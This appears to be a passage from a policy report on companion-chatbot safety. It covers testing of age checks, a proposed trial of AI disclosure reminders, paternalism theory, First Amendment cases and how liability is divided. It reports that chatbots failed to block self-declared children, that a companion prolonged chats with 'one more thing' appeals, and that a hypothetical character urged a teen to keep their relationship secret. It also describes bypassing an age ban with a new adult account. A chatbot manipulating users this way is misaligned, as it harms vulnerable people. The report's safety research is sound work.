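In a compliance test, a tester opens an account, follows a script and records what the product does. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues ran 1,050 scripted experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. In 720 of them, their software posed as a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. After explicit statements such as "I am 9 years old", the chatbots identified the user as under 13 in at least 93% of checks. None blocked the child, although the companies' policies generally barred under-13s, and the chatbots suggested talking to an adult in only two experiments. The researchers looked for a block only within the same chat, so they would have missed any later restriction on the account.

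For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) walked through 30 companion apps in December 2025, from sign-up to account deletion. Twenty-one confirmed the user's age in the app, and two offered a check by an outside company. Fourteen showed a disclaimer about AI, but nine of those put it at the top of the chat, where new messages pushed it out of view. Only two kept a disclaimer visible throughout. For ethical reasons, the researchers' script didn't mention self-harm, so the walkthroughs couldn't test crisis protocols.

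A good test also tries the obvious workaround. Deepsee.io, a firm that vets advertising space, used a fresh device to test Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. According to PPC Land's *Deepsee buyers lose age ratings on 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps* (2026), the ban worked for an account with a child's birth date, but a new account with an adult's birth date got full access on the same device within minutes. Character.AI's age model might have caught the second account later, but a child could have had many conversations by then.

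Age checks on pornography sites have similar weaknesses. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) surveyed 154 sites in four European countries and found that cheap, widely available attacks could defeat some of the checks. It concluded that many checks did more to satisfy regulators than to protect children.

Regulators can require companies to disclose information that a test account can't reveal. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to answer questions about July to September 2025. None had robust age checks. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in users' messages, and Chub AI and Nomi did not check all their models for harmful material. eSafety reports that Chub AI then withdrew from Australia, while the other three made or promised changes.

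Results from tests of chatbot protections go out of date quickly. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) describes Common Sense Media's tests with accounts modelled on teenagers, which covered risks including eating disorders and dangerous advice. In an earlier assessment, reported by Futurism, the group found that every companion app it tested relied on users to state their own age. The group later criticised how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, and Meta replied that the test predated "important updates" (Education Week, 2025). That may well be true, and the only way to find out is to repeat the test.

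Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for repeatable tests in *Playing Games with My Heart*. They evaluated five companion apps on factory-reset phones with a fixed script, and two people independently annotated most of the recordings. They also reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours and recorded any notifications. The same steps would show whether an operator turns off push notifications for a child, as Adam's Law will require. To test the law's one-hour session limit, a tester could keep chatting past the hour, open a new chat, and then switch to the website.

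Protections that depend on the model's words must be tested many times. A chatbot that passes all of 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Different teams' results are also hard to combine. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) points out that no reproducible quantitative framework existed for comparing the safety of companion apps under identical conditions.

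### Do users notice it, and what do they do next?

Asking people whether they saw a notice isn't enough. In the political persuasion experiment described earlier, nearly 30% of those who saw no AI label remembered one. A better test is to compare people who got the notice with people who didn't, and to ask what the notice means. Researchers could ask a teenager, for instance, to explain what the chatbot will remember tomorrow or when it might alert a parent. They should ask again after a month, when the notice is no longer new.

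Operators can measure behaviour precisely on their own service but usually can't see when a user moves to another. Deepsee.io counted 4,346 companion apps, which suggests that switching is easy. A trial therefore needs to measure each participant's total use across services, using either the phone's own records or software that participants agree to install.

Participants' own reports can mislead too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly.

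### Why fewer minutes don't prove less harm

Suppose an app has 900 casual users who chat for 40 minutes a day and 100 dependent users who chat for three hours. A new break prompt halves the casual users' time but has no effect on the dependent users. Average daily use falls by a third, from 54 minutes to 36, but the users who were in trouble are no better off.

Zhao and colleagues' trial gives another reason to doubt that minutes of use are a good measure of harm. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did, and participants saw more people in person. The benefit was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but not for those who had used it for more minutes a day.

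This is good evidence that even practical uses of AI can make people slightly lonelier, though the participants were volunteers willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. If giving up AI altogether changes loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a gentler measure such as a notice will probably change it by less, although companion users might respond more strongly.

### A trial of AI disclosure reminders

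No long trial has yet tested repeated reminders on users of companion chatbots. Such a trial should measure the effect of the reminder's wording separately from the effect of the interruption, since either could account for any benefit.

**Participants.** The trial would recruit adults who use a companion app for at least 45 minutes on most days. They could live in California, which doesn't require repeated reminders for adults. In New York, the operator would break the law if one group didn't get the reminders.

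The trial would randomly assign users to three groups, all of which would see one AI notice at the start of each day. The first group would see nothing more. The second would also get a reminder after every 30 minutes of total daily use that the companion is an AI and not a person. The third would get a message of the same size at the same times that only suggests a break. The trial would last 12 weeks, long enough for people to start ignoring the messages.

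**Outcomes.** The main outcome would be a dependence score at week 12, and the main comparison would be between the AI reminder and no reminder. Researchers would also measure loneliness, sleep, contact with people, and time spent on all chatbots. Short daily questions would record sleep and social contact better than a single survey at the end.

Researchers would analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who quit the app, and would keep surveying them. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey. If the unhappiest users drop out of one group more often than the other, that group will look healthier than it is.

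**Stopping rules.** An independent board would review distress scores every two weeks and stop the reminders if they were clearly making people worse, without waiting for the level of proof needed to show a benefit. Anyone who reported suicidal thoughts would get help at once and stop receiving reminders. The board would also have to read serious cases one by one, because there would be too few to detect a pattern statistically.

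Researchers would identify heavy users and isolated users from answers and records collected before the trial, since the reminders might change later use. They would publish separate results for each group, because a small average benefit could hide harm to people with nobody else to talk to.

### How many people it needs

Trials usually use a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding an effect if the reminder does nothing. They are usually designed to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is the chosen size. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal-sized groups, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people.

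To detect a fall in a rare event's rate from *p* to *q*, a trial needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)² people in each group. One starting rate in the table is 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

| Change the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations in a dependence score | 175 |
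| 0.1 standard deviations in a dependence score | 1,570 |
| An event rate cut from 0.15% to 0.10% | 78,000 |
| An event rate cut from 0.015% to 0.010% | 780,000 |

A change of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average user from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for dependence, and small trials easily miss such a small effect. The trial that compared Replika with word games could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in a simple comparison, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but, with the help of repeated surveys, found one of 0.10, so their result needs a larger replication.

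The trial also has to allow for people who drop out. If 30% do, it needs to recruit about 2,240 people per group, or 6,700 in all. Longer studies lose far more people. *Living with AI Companions* kept 37.1% of its participants after about a year. But adjusting for each person's starting score can cut the number needed by about half if starting and final scores are closely related.

Reporting separate results for isolated users requires even more participants. If a quarter of those who finish the study are isolated, each group has about 390 isolated users, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations but not 0.1. The researchers could deliberately recruit more isolated users.

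University researchers could run this trial without an operator's help by showing the messages through their own software, much as Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services with a browser extension. Paying 6,700 participants $22.25 each, the amount Zhao and colleagues paid for a full set of surveys, would cost about $150,000.

Only an operator could run the trial of the 0.15% event rate alone, because it needs about 156,000 people (about 0.02% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users) and a way to detect signs of suicidal planning in their chats. It would be wrong to withhold crisis help from half the participants, but an operator could compare two legally compliant versions of a protection. Even then, a fall in detected suicidal talk could mean that users had learned to hide it.

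### Comparing states

Researchers who can't get an operator's cooperation can test a protection using the laws' different start dates, which run from November 2025 in New York to 2027 in nine other states.

Suppose the share of teenagers who report strong dependence on a chatbot falls from 10% to 9% in Washington after its law takes effect, and rises from 10% to 11% in a similar state without such a law. The law's estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points, because Washington's share would presumably have risen by one point without it. Researchers could also compare Washington's hourly reminders for minors with Iowa's, which appear every three hours.

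The method assumes that the states would have changed in the same way without the laws, which is hard to check when chatbots change every few months. Each law also imposes several duties at once, so if dependence fell in Washington, researchers couldn't credit the reminders alone. Companies may give teenagers in every state the same protections, as OpenAI seems to have done with ChatGPT for Teens. Outcomes would then improve in the states without a law too, and an effective law would appear useless.

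There are also few states to compare. Surveying 100,000 teenagers doesn't solve this, because anything else that happens in Washington in 2027 could affect all the teenagers there. The comparison also needs answers from before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In early December 2026, researchers had less than four weeks left to survey Washington's teenagers.

From July 2027, users' time limits in California will end at 18, which will allow another comparison. Researchers could survey people who are a few months younger or older than 18. Many people leave school or home around that age, so the survey should also include people of the same ages in a state without limits.

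### What the laws will reveal

California's laws will produce a lot of information, but the public will see only part of it. The table draws on SB 243 and the text of Adam's Law posted on GovBuddy.

| Information | First due | Who will see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crisis referrals | July 1, 2027, then yearly | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from the reports |
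| Risk assessments | From July 1, 2027, before a new or substantially modified chatbot is released | The operator and its auditor; no duty to publish |
| Tests of safety features with families | January 1, 2028, then every two years | The same |
| Independent audits | January 1, 2029, for existing chatbots, then every two years | The attorney general gets a summary, and the public a shorter one |

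The referral counts will be easy to misread. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal ideation but doesn't define them. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, switching to the stricter detector would cut referrals from 11,335 to 1,899 while missing more people at risk. Someone who saw only the totals might think users had become safer. The counts would be much easier to interpret if they were reported with the number of users and any change of detector.

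Audits should reveal more, because the auditor's report must describe how the operator tested its protections. But the attorney general can get the full report only "for cause", the operator may redact trade secrets, and the report then stays confidential. Operators may also restrict auditors' note-taking. Because of the exemption for smaller companies, many companion apps may go unaudited until 2032.

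An audit is also only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies. European law bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors judged this by the age users had stated. A Californian auditor could similarly confirm that an operator follows its procedures without finding out whether they make children safer.

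The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes a June version of a parallel bill that would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required yearly public figures on compliance. Adam's Law includes neither requirement. A study for Virginia's legislature, JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), recommends that chatbot laws require enough transparency to build an evidence base, and that legislators review each law's effects once it is in force. California could start by requiring operators to publish the tests they must already run with families.

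## When protecting users becomes paternalism

Even if a trial showed that a two-hour daily cap made adults less dependent on companion chatbots, it might still be wrong to impose one. An adult who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening may know what it is and what the risks are, and still prefer it to what they would otherwise do. Interfering with a person's choice for their own good is paternalism. Philosophers call it soft when the choice is uninformed or not voluntary, and hard when the person understands the choice and makes it freely.

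### Four theories of when to interfere

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." But he made exceptions that fit chatbots well. If a man is about to cross a dangerous bridge, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that stops him from thinking clearly. Mill also let the state require warning labels on poisons, because no buyer can wish not to know what the bottle contains. That reasoning supports an initial notice that a companion is an AI, but not repeated notices to a user who already knows.

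The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a theory of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under this theory, the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if the state must intervene briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. Ignorance, pressure and mental illness make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was more serious or harder to reverse.

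Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Nudge* (2008) that somebody has to choose the default, so it might as well be one that people would welcome. A nudge leaves every option open and must be "easy and cheap to avoid". A limit meets this condition if an adult can lift it with one tap, but not if lifting it requires a passport. Under Adam's Law, an adult who declines an age check may be unable to lift the child's two-hour limit, which would make it a fixed cap for that adult.

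Sarah Conly defends coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably act in ways that defeat their own goals, as when people who want a long life smoke, and that nudges don't help people who ignore them. She considers coercion justified if the conduct conflicts with the person's long-term goals, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no other measure would be more efficient.

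The table covers four measures: a reminder, a default limit the user can lift, a fixed cap and a ban. It shows the strongest one that each theory would probably allow.

| | A 15-year-old | A lonely adult who knows the risks | An adult in a delusional episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | A ban, if it does more good than harm | A default limit | A cap or ban until the episode ends |
| Feinberg | Up to a ban, depending on maturity and the harm | A default limit, or a brief pause to check that the choice is voluntary | A cap or ban until the episode ends |
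| Thaler and Sunstein | A default limit; anything stronger needs another argument | A default limit | A default limit, which the person may simply lift |
| Conly | A ban, if it passes her four tests | A ban, if it passes her four tests | A ban, if it passes her four tests |

Supporters of regulation can reply that the user's choice wasn't free to begin with, because operators design companions to hold people's attention. There is evidence for this. In the farewell experiment described earlier, a character with "one more thing" to say kept people chatting for about a minute and a half after they had said goodbye. Mill made a similar point about sellers of alcohol, whose interest in promoting drunkenness he thought was "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them.

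But this reply mainly supports restrictions on the operator. If a hook keeps people in a chat, the obvious remedy is to ban the hook. A cap would also restrict people who would have stayed without the hook.

### What companions do for lonely adults

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to the chatbot and by about the same after talking to a person. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing, and the small fall after YouTube wasn't statistically significant. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

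In a second experiment, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of 6 points during a session. Over the week, however, loneliness fell at least as fast in a control group that only answered questions. The companion repeatedly relieved loneliness, but there was no evidence that the relief built up.

A third experiment gave 1,381 adults one of three chatbots. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no measurable effect. People felt far more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 points against 25). The warmth that may encourage attachment also seems to provide most of the relief, so designers who make a companion colder might protect some adults but would deprive others of the warmth they came for.

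Longer trials are less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that in the texting trial mentioned earlier, which followed 296 new university students for two weeks, a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary. The three-week Replika trial also found no effect on loneliness, but it gave little support to fears of addiction or withdrawal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports that the chatbot group had a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

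Evidence of long-term harm to the average adult is also weak. In *Living with AI Companions*, heavier use was linked to less time with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but this indirect link was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use. The study also wasn't an experiment.

An adult who says that a companion chatbot gets them through the evening is probably right that it helps that evening. Manoli and colleagues found that heavy users valued a chatbot's constant availability and unlimited tolerance, which few friends can match. A fixed cap on use would end that constant availability. Even Conly's theory doesn't currently support such a cap, since nobody has shown that it would work or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

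### What happened when Replika changed

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults in other countries. Companions that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject".

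De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Far more people were posting, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On March 24 the company let people who had joined before February go back to their original companions.

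Upset people are more likely to post, so these figures don't measure how many users suffered. In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could restore the old version. Those who imagined an unchanged companion, with no option to restore the old version, rated it at 8. The option to go back reduced imagined grief, which isn't the same as real grief.

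Users of general assistants can react the same way. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts how a backlash led the company to restore the old model temporarily for paying users. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) said the switch was "seriously like meeting a new person".

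The distress is a harm caused by intervening, and it falls on the people the measure is supposed to help. It doesn't prove that these relationships were good for them, and a critic could fairly take it as evidence of dependence and of how much power a company has over users who are attached to its product. Still, an operator that has to remove a feature should give adults plenty of warning and, where the law allows, let existing users keep it for a while.

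### The adult in a delusional episode

Mill and Feinberg would both allow interference with someone who believes that a chatbot is sending him secret orders. If he threatens another person, stopping him isn't paternalism. But protecting him is difficult in practice. A reminder may do nothing, because delusions resist contrary evidence. He can lift a default limit. A fixed cap might work, but the operator first has to recognise that he is ill.

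Signs of psychosis or mania are rarer than signs of suicidal planning, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, the first detector in the earlier crisis example would correctly flag 630 of a million users and wrongly flag 9,993. An automatic cap would restrict about 16 people who weren't ill for every one who was, and some of those wrongly restricted would be novelists or people worried about a relative.

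The model would do better to stop affirming the delusion and suggest that the user contact someone they trust, since a false alarm would then do much less harm. The operator could reserve a temporary cap on use for cases that a trained person has reviewed. Someone who has had manic episodes could also plan ahead while well, by choosing a nightly limit that takes a week to lift and naming a trusted contact. This needs no detector, and it enforces the user's own decision.

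### Older teenagers and teenagers without support

None of the four theories gives a 15-year-old the same claim to be left alone that an adult has. Teenagers have less relationship experience to compare a companion chatbot with, and they may find it harder to see why a company would want them to keep using it. But these reasons apply much more strongly to a 13-year-old than to someone a month short of 18.

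Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning ability reached adult levels at around 16, while qualities such as impulse control and resistance to peer pressure matured later. A 16-year-old may therefore be able to set a sensible daily chat limit in advance, but struggle to stop when they reach it. This supports letting older teenagers set some limits themselves, provided they can't lift them on impulse.

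Adam's Law relaxes a few of its rules once users turn 16, but the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18.

A ban is hardest to defend for teenagers with nobody at home to turn to. A gay 16-year-old with hostile parents may find a chatbot the only safe place to ask a question, and can't ask those parents to lift a limit. But companion apps are a poor place to turn, since they did far worse than general assistants in the simulated teenage crises described earlier. It would be better to keep a safe general assistant open to these teenagers and let another trusted adult, such as a school counsellor, unlock some settings, a power that Adam's Law gives only to parents.

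### The free-speech objection in American courts

In the United States, opponents of these laws usually cite the First Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies. OpenAI can therefore cap its users' time, but a state that orders it to do so may have to defend the order in court.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of its content, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally or regardless of its content. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. At an early stage of the case over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge declined to hold that it was.

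The Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985) lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their commercial speech if the duty isn't too burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is an AI probably qualifies, but a health warning is much easier to challenge. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, is fighting mental health warnings on social media in several states. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls New York's labels "state-scripted", and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

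FIRE, a free-speech group, also objects to chatbot bills that require AI disclosure reminders. One of them, New York's S 5668, would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. FIRE objects on speech grounds, but a stronger objection is that the bill would cut people off when they might have nobody else to talk to, and they would learn not to mention suicide.

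**Minors' access to speech.** In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". NetChoice relies on this line of cases. MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues Virginia Over Law Limiting Teens' Social Media Use* describes NetChoice's challenge to a Virginia law that limits under-16s to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent consents. That law is the closest parallel to California's chatbot limits. NetChoice argues that Virginia can't show the limit is necessary, since parents already have tools to control their children's use.

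**Age checks on adults.** In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors and may therefore require proof of age. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw the burden on adults as incidental. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material.

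The *Paxton* decision helps states that want laws requiring age checks for sexual role-play with chatbots. It offers less support for age checks on chats about friendship or homework, because minors have a right to most conversation on those subjects. Lower courts may still extend the decision. In June 2026, Techdirt, a technology site that opposes such laws, reported that a federal appeals court had ruled for Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. The site linked the ruling to *Paxton*.

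Other rulings on social media have favored the states, at least for now. In its challenge to California's social media law, NetChoice (2024) argued that states can't impede adults' access to speech to protect minors. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of that law stand and ruled that the challenge to its age checks was premature because they wouldn't start until 2027. Adam's Law borrows its standard for age checks from the same law, so a later ruling could affect chatbots too.

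The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age checks on social media while a lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block everyone in the state instead, which shows how a law meant for minors can deprive adults of a service.

App-store laws have met more resistance. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Texas law that required app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for each download by a minor. He compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. California's age signal should be easier to defend, since it doesn't require proof of age or block downloads.

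No court appears to have ruled yet on a First Amendment challenge to a companion-chatbot law. The nearest cases from 2026 involve Elon Musk's company xAI. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports the company's suit against a law on algorithmic discrimination. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a judge refused to block a ban on tools that make sexualised images of people. Neither case is very informative about chatbots that act as friends.

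Courts seem fairly likely to uphold limits on sexual material for minors and requirements for a plain AI notice. Time limits that a parent can lift are less certain to survive. New York's bans on opinions and flattery seem the most likely to be struck down, because they depend on what the chatbot says.

### Civil-liberties groups, industry and their critics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to age checks mainly because a service can't identify children without checking adults too. Adults may then hesitate to ask about an illness or a violent partner, and people without documents may lose access altogether. Sugue (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* that NetChoice makes a similar argument against Vermont's law on designing websites for children. The objection is strong against checks that require identity documents, but much weaker against systems in which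 a phone sends the user's age bracket.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the GUARD Act for different reasons. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that companions can serve minors as tutors or coaches, and that the bill gives parents no way to consent. It also says that a blanket ban doesn't account for differences in maturity, even between two 16-year-olds. ITIF would rather have companies disclose what kinds of conversations their companions may have with children and offer customisable parental controls.

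ITIF's point about maturity is good, but parental controls are a weak alternative. Few parents have used similar controls on social media, and the Texas mother who testified to the Senate had set up parental controls before a chatbot harmed her son. ITIF also says most young people use companions as tools and don't confuse them with friends. That may be true, but about a third of teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey relied on them for social interaction or relationships.

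Supporters of the laws reply that states already restrict what companies can sell to children. The America First Policy Institute argues that if the government may restrict a physical product, it may restrict the digital counterpart. This argument works well for pornography, which shops can't sell to minors, but less well for companion chatbots, because their closest physical counterpart is a conversation, which states rarely regulate. The comparison with a product fits features such as notifications and time limits much better than it fits a chatbot's opinions.

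### Four questions to ask about a measure

The theories and legal tests overlap enough to suggest four questions for designing or judging a protection. How serious is the harm, including how likely and how reversible it is? How voluntary is the user's choice? How well does the measure work? Would a less restrictive one be enough? As Feinberg suggested, the first two answers have to be weighed together. A small risk justifies little interference even when the user's choice is confused, while a risk of death can justify a lot.

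| Measure | Harm | Choice | Does it work? | Lighter option | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI notice for every adult | Deception | Uninformed without it | Yes, for anyone who doesn't know | None needed | Require it |
| Reminders every three hours for a lonely adult | Uncertain | Mostly voluntary | Untested | One notice and honest answers | Don't require them |
| A limit an adult sets and can lift the next day | Uncertain | Voluntary | Cut phone use by 16% in one trial | A usage display | Offer it |
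| A fixed two-hour cap for a lonely adult | Uncertain | Mostly voluntary | Untested | A self-set limit | Reject it |
| A temporary cap for a delusional adult | Serious | Largely involuntary | Untested, with many false alarms | Stop affirming the delusion; involve a trusted contact | Use only after a person reviews the case |
| A two-hour limit for a 15-year-old that a parent can lift | Serious for some | Partly voluntary | Weak evidence from games | A break prompt, which probably does little | Acceptable while researchers test it |
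| A ban on sexual and romantic role-play for a 15-year-old | Serious | Partly voluntary | Depends on the age check and the model | None that is reliable | Require it |
| A ban on all chatbots for a 15-year-old | Serious for some | Partly voluntary | Easy to evade | Ban only the dangerous features | Reject it |

Reasonable people could fill in some of the table's cells differently, especially for the two-hour limit, but the table shows where they disagree. Someone who thinks three hours of chatbot use a day seriously harms most teenagers will accept weaker evidence that a limit works than someone who thinks it harms only a few. Where the evidence is weak, lawmakers could make a limit expire after two years unless a trial supports it, so that a useless restriction doesn't last indefinitely.

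## Who is responsible: developers, operators, app stores, parents and users

Even a well-justified protection needs someone to build it, pay for it and take responsibility if it fails. When a chatbot harms a teenager, the company that trained the model, the company that sold the app, the store that listed it and the parents who bought the phone can each point, perhaps correctly, to someone else who might have prevented the harm.

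### Cost, profit and knowledge

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use 200 companion apps built on the same developer's model. The developer could spend $2 million training the model to refuse sexual role-play with users who say they are minors. If each app built its own filter for $50,000, the total would be $10 million. If each family spent five hours supervising, the total would be half a million hours. The developer looks like the right party to hold responsible, provided its fix works about as well as the others.

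Another principle is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm. Otherwise, a company that earns more when a lonely teenager chats for longer keeps the revenue while the family bears the harm. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to look for protections that legislators haven't thought of. But a company may profit from a risk it can do little about. An app store, for example, may take a share of every subscription without seeing any of the chats.

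Responsibility can also depend on who knows of the danger. A company that knows a particular child is suicidal has a stronger duty to that child than one that knows only that some of its users must be suicidal. This principle has to cover what a company could easily have learned as well as what it knew, or it will have the same weakness as SB 243's knowledge standard.

### A teenager and a romance app

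Suppose a 15-year-old boy downloads a romance app from an app store. An eight-person company built the app, which sends his messages to a model that a large developer runs on its own servers. He pays $10 a month, of which the store takes $1.50 and the developer gets $1. Within two months he is talking to one character until two in the morning. The character tells him to keep their relationship secret, and one night the boy writes that he can't see a way out.

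| Party | Monthly income from him | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $7.50, before other costs | His messages, his hours and, if it asked the phone, his age bracket | Keep him out of the app, or run a crisis protocol |
| Developer | $1 | The text of his messages, but probably not who he was | Train the model to refuse romance with minors; drop customers who don't check ages |
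| App store | $1.50 | His age bracket and what the app was for | Rate the app for adults; test its protections before listing it |
| Parents | None | That he was tired and withdrawn | Keep the phone out of his bedroom; ask him about it |
| The boy | None; he pays $10 | Everything in the chats | Stop, or tell someone |

All three principles point to the operator. It earns the most from the boy, knows more about his use than anyone but him, and can easily request his age bracket. Its small size justifies giving it simple rules and ready-made tools but does not excuse it, because the boy is in as much danger as he would be on a large company's app.

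The developer comes next, because one improvement to the model reaches every app built on it. But the operator can undo some of that work, for instance by telling the model that all its users are adults. If the operator downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, the developer can't see messages or cut off the service.

An app store can check an app once for everyone who downloads it. Korabench found a crisis hotline number that didn't work, which a store reviewer could have discovered with one phone call. But the store can't see that one boy has stopped sleeping, and his parents, who can, may not know why. The boy knew more than anyone, but he was 15 and the character was urging him to keep quiet. An adult who knew what the app was and kept using it would bear much more of the responsibility.

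### Garcia v. Character Technologies

On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed in a lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought over his death. This was an important early ruling on how to divide responsibility, but it did not decide who was at fault, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. The alleged defects included having no age check and no tools for reporting problems. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so Conway's distinction makes it easier to sue a company over a missing age check than over what a character says. The distinction is close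 to the one between interface measures and output measures.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, thinks the distinction between an app's design and its speech makes no sense. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression. He has a point about features such as a character's plea when a user says goodbye, which is both a design choice and a line of dialogue. But a court can decide whether an app checked a boy's age without reading his chats. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment rules out any duty to check ages online. A month later, the Supreme Court's *Paxton* decision undercut that argument, at least for sexual material.

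Conway provisionally refused to treat the chatbot's output as speech. But according to the Free Speech Center, she found that users have a right to receive the chatbot's "speech" and that Character Technologies could assert that right on their behalf as a defence.

According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway also let Sewell's mother argue that Google, though not the app's operator, was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. Google replied that it did not create, design or manage the app or any part of it.

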